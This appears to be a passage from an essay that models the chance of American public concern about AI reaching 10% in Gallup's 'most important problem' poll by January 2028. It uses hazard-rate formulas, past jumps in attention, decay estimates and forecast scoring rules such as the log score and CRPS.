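h(t) = h₀ × C(t) × A(t) × E(t) × N(t).

Here h₀ is the ordinary rate. The other four terms are multipliers for the technology's capability, public access to it, its effects on people's lives, and the room available in the news. A multiplier of 1 means the technology matches an average issue in that respect. If h stays constant, the chance of a jump within T years is 1 − exp(−hT).

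Capability matters mainly because it makes more triggers possible. A system that can break into computers or do an accountant's job can cause events that a weaker one can't. But in 2020 and early 2022, new abilities that only developers could use drew little public attention, so a forecaster shouldn't raise the rate just because benchmark scores improve.

**Public access** was the main reason ChatGPT drew attention. Wider access to chatbots probably can't raise the rate much further, because about half of American adults already use them. Access to a new kind of product, such as a household robot, would be a better reason to increase this multiplier.

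**Personal effects** may have the most room to grow as a source of public attention. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Ortutay and Sanders quote a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern about AI is losing work to self-driving trucks. But people who lose their jobs may still tell Gallup that the problem is unemployment rather than technology.

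**Room in the news** affects small jumps in attention more than large ones. A large event can displace other concerns. When mentions of terrorism rose by 13 points in December 2015, mentions of the economy fell from 17% to 9%. Race relations reached 19% in June 2020 even though about as many people were naming the coronavirus, but a smaller AI story would have been less likely to gain attention that month. There was also little room in late October 2026, when the economy, health care and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities.

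Suppose a forecaster chooses multipliers of 2 for capability, 3 for access, 2 for personal effects and 0.8 for a crowded agenda. Together they multiply the rate by 9.6, from 0.56% to 5.4% a year, which makes the chance of a jump to 10% within 15 months 6.5%. These multipliers are guesses, because four past jumps are too few to estimate four effects. If every guess is 50% too high, the final rate is about five times what it should be (1.5⁴ = 5.1). The exercise is still useful because the forecaster has to state how much she expects each change to matter.

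Scheduled triggers need separate treatment, because a yearly rate spreads the risk evenly over the calendar. For each election, hearing or announced release, the forecaster should estimate the chance, p, that it pushes attention past the threshold *and* that attention is still there on the date in question. If the unscheduled triggers have a probability P, the combined chance is

1 − (1 − P)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

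Most of these p values should be small. Ortutay and Sanders note that data centers were prominent in major races before the 2026 midterms, yet technology stayed at 1% on Gallup's list that October. Product releases fall between the two types. AI companies will certainly release new models in 2027, but outsiders rarely know the dates, so they are easier to include in the yearly rate until a company announces a date.

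### Will 10% of Americans name AI in January 2028?

The question is whether at least 10% of respondents in Gallup's January 2028 poll will name AI or the advancement of computers and technology as the country's most important problem. A jump in the spring of 2027 that fades by the summer won't count. The forecaster therefore needs the chance that a large enough jump is still in progress in January:

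P = 1 − exp(−λqw).

λ (lambda) is the number of jumps in attention to AI per year, q is the share of them large enough to take Gallup's figure to 10%, and w is the average number of years it stays there. Multiplying the three gives the average number of large jumps in progress at any moment. The exponential is the chance that there are none, assuming that jumps happen independently.

Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of jumps are large enough (q = 0.25) and that they last six months (w = 0.5). The formula then gives a probability of 6% if jumps occur once every two years (λ = 0.5) and 22% if they occur twice a year (λ = 2).

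Past data can replace these inputs, starting with w. In the table of past jumps, the four issues spent 15, 1, 1 and 14 months at 10% or more, an average of 7.75 months, or 0.65 years. The average is the right figure to use even though none of the four durations was close to it. Counting only the first 15 months is also correct here, because AI was at 1% in October 2026 and any jump has to come after that.

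News coverage and searches show two very large jumps in attention to AI in just under four years, one after ChatGPT's launch and one in September 2026, so λ is about 0.5 a year. AI is now more capable and more widely used, and more people inside AI companies are speaking publicly about its dangers, so a forecaster could reasonably double λ to 1.

The hardest input to estimate is q, but 10% seems a fair estimate. Neither of AI's two jumps took Gallup's figure to even 3%. A standard rule for small samples adds one success and one failure, which gives (0 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 25%, but it assumes beforehand that half of all jumps would be large enough, which is far too generous. Suppose instead that there have been five media storms a year since 2001, or 128 in total. Gallup's articles describe nine sudden rises to double digits in that time, including those that started above 2%, so about 7% of storms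 would have had such an effect. The estimate for AI is higher because its jumps were larger than an ordinary storm.

| Jumps per year (λ) | q = 5% | q = 10% | q = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 3% | 8% |
| 1 | 3% | 6% | 15% |
| 2 | 6% | 12% | 28% |

With λ = 1 and q = 10%, sudden jumps give a 6% chance. Two other routes remain. One is a gradual rise like inflation's, for which 3% seems reasonable. Inflation needed about ten months to go from under 3% to 10%, so there is time, but Gallup might count many of the complaints under unemployment. The other is a scheduled trigger. The presidential primary campaign will be under way in January 2028 and a candidate could make AI a central issue, but elections so rarely lift a new subject this far that 1% is enough. Combining the three gives

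1 − 0.94 × 0.97 × 0.99 = 10%.

This is about 25 times the chance for an ordinary issue at the bottom of Gallup's list, which is 0.56% × 0.65, or about 0.4%. It is also far below the chance implied by Metaculus forecasters in July 2026. If their estimate of 11.7% was a median, they thought AI was more likely than not to reach 10%. AI would need about 11 jumps a year for this formula to give a chance above 50% with the same w and q.

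The result depends heavily on judgment. Using the table's lowest and highest values for sudden jumps, and leaving the other two routes unchanged, gives a range of about 6% to 31%. The formula is most useful for finding out what two forecasters disagree about. If one expects 30% and the other 6%, they can check whether they differ on how often AI will dominate the news or on how many people will then call it the country's main problem.

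The chance that AI reaches 10% in *any* poll by January 2028 doesn't depend on how long it stays there, so the forecaster replaces w with the full 1.25 years. With λ = 1 and q = 10%, the chance from sudden jumps rises from 6% to 12%.

### Once a jump has begun

The first full poll after a trigger is a strong early indicator. All four issues in the reference class reached 10% in the first poll that showed any rise. If an event dominates the news for weeks and the next poll taken entirely after it shows 1%, as happened in October 2026, that event probably won't take the issue to 10% later. Some smaller or slower jumps are exceptions. After a white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in August 2017, mentions of race relations rose from 7% to 12% in September and then 14% in October.

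Gallup usually interviews in the first half or two thirds of the month, so a poll's result depends partly on when the trigger occurs. A trigger halfway through the interviews can affect only the answers of people interviewed after it. If the trigger comes just after the interviews end, attention has several weeks to fade before the next poll. Until then, daily counts of news stories, searches and page views can show whether attention is still growing.

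A forecaster can also consider whether the cause is continuing. Terrorism and COVID-19 stayed above 10% for more than a year because people feared further attacks and infections. Guns fell below 10% within a month in 2018, after a single shooting, and race relations did so in 2015, after a wave of protests. By this standard, attention to an AI researcher's resignation should fade quickly, whereas monthly layoffs or repeated cyberattacks on hospitals could hold attention for much longer.

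A breakdown by group can show how durable a jump is. After Floyd's death, the share of Black Americans who mentioned race relations rose from 8% to 34%, then fell to 24% that autumn and 13% by the winter. The share among White Americans halved over the summer. But all three groups that Gallup tracked still mentioned race more in January 2021 than before his death, and the total was 10%, compared with 4% in May 2020. A forecast of a complete return to the old baseline would have been too low.

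The decay of attention is hard to extrapolate from the first two polls. Terrorism fell from 46% in October 2001 to 37% in November (Gallup), which implies a half-life of about three months. At that rate it would have been at 4% the following September, but it was at 19%. COVID-19 fell from 45% in early April 2020 to 20% in early June, a pace that would have put it below 10% by August. Instead it climbed back to 35% when infections rose again (UPI, 2020).

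A safer method is to weigh a fast decay against a slow one. Suppose AI's baseline is 1% and a jump takes it to 13%. If the jump has a half-life of one month, as most jumps after shootings and protests do, the next poll should show about 7%. If it has a half-life of nine months, as terrorism did in its first year, the next poll should show about 12%. The forecaster weights each possibility, mainly by whether the cause is continuing, and revises the weights when the poll comes out. A gap of five points is about four standard errors in a Gallup poll, so one more poll would nearly settle which rate applies. The forecaster would then treat a new trigger as a new jump, with its own size and date.

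Past jumps in attention to an issue are a weak guide to the size of the next. Attacks in quick succession in Paris and San Bernardino raised mentions of terrorism in Gallup's polling to 16% in December 2015, the highest level in about a decade. Gallup had earlier noted that each rise since 2001 was smaller than the one before, from which a forecaster might have concluded that the public was getting used to terrorism.

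### Scoring forecasts of rare jumps

Forecasts of attention are skewed, because the most likely result is no change and the main alternative is a very large rise. Scoring a forecast by how far a single number falls from the result rewards forecasters for ignoring the possibility of a large rise. Two scoring rules avoid this by using all the probabilities the forecaster assigned.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0, and lower scores are worse. Someone who gave 10% to an event that happened scores ln(0.1) = −2.30, and someone who gave it no chance scores minus infinity.

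The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far the forecast was from the result in the units of the question, here percentage points:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx.

F(x) is the forecast probability that the result will be x or less, and y is the actual result. The term in square brackets equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. A lower CRPS is better. When the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the size of the error.

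Suppose there is really a 90% chance that Gallup's figure will be 1% and a 10% chance that it will be 15%. The table compares a forecaster who gives those probabilities with one who is certain of 1% and one who is certain of the average, 2.4%.

| Forecast | CRPS if the result is 1% | CRPS if the result is 15% | Average CRPS | Log score if 1% | Log score if 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 1%, 10% on 15% | 0.14 | 11.34 | 1.26 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
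| Certain of 1% | 0 | 14 | 1.40 | 0 | −∞ |
| Certain of 2.4% | 1.4 | 12.6 | 2.52 | −∞ | −∞ |

The honest forecast has the best average on both scores. But its advantage over a forecast that treats 1% as certain is small on the CRPS, and nine times out of ten the person who ignored the jump gets the better score. The log score penalizes that person much more heavily when a jump comes, so it is the better choice for a yes-or-no question such as whether AI will reach 10%. The CRPS suits a question about the exact figure because it gives credit for being close.

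One year's result is almost no evidence of skill. Suppose one forecaster always gives a jump a 10% chance, another always gives it 1%, and 10% is correct. The first scores an average of 0.14 points per question higher on the log score, so after about 20 independent questions the evidence would favor her by about 18 to 1. Twenty forecasts about AI in the same month wouldn't be independent. A forecaster could gather evidence faster by making the same kind of forecast for all 28 of Gallup's low-ranking categories every year, although a single crisis could still move several of them. She should also score the persistence forecast on the same questions, with some spread around the latest value so that a single surprise doesn't give it a log score of minus infinity.

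### Unique triggers and forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasters can use past jumps in attention to estimate how often jumps will happen without naming the next trigger. Every trigger is unique, and nobody could have listed the Parkland shooting, a new coronavirus and Coxon's resignation in advance. But an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, race relations jumped on Gallup's list in 2014, 2015, 2016, 2017 and 2020 after events that differed in almost every detail.

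The objection applies more strongly to the choice of reference class. The four sudden jumps followed terrorist attacks, protests over police killings, a school shooting and a pandemic. None was about a technology, and three of the four involved deaths in televised events. If AI needs something similar to reach 10%, the forecaster should not count the two jumps it has had so far, and should instead estimate the chance of a deadly AI accident or attack. That would probably lower λ and raise both q and w.

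Jumps also aren't independent, though the formula assumes they are. They can come in clusters, like those over race in 2014 and 2015, which makes long quiet periods more likely. For the same average number of jumps, clustering makes the chance that at least one is in progress in January 2028 lower than the formula gives.

Another objection is that publishing a forecast can change what it predicts. A campaign group that reads of a likely surge in 2027 might save its advertising for that year, and a company might delay a release to avoid it. A forecaster can allow for this by publishing a number that stays correct after people have read it. Suppose the chance of a jump would be 10% if nobody saw a forecast, and that publishing a probability of p raises it to 0.10 + 0.05p. The forecaster then needs

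p = 0.10 + 0.05p, so p = 0.10 / 0.95 = 10.5%.

The adjustment is small because it assumes that the forecast has little effect on the outcome, which is realistic for most forecasts of attention. Few people read them, and moving Gallup's figure from 1% to 10% would require more than 20 million adults to change their answers. A forecast can have a large effect if it becomes news, as Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction did. A forecaster with that kind of audience can have someone else keep a dated copy of the forecast and publish it after the result is known. This prevents the forecast from affecting the outcome, but it also means that nobody can use it to prepare.
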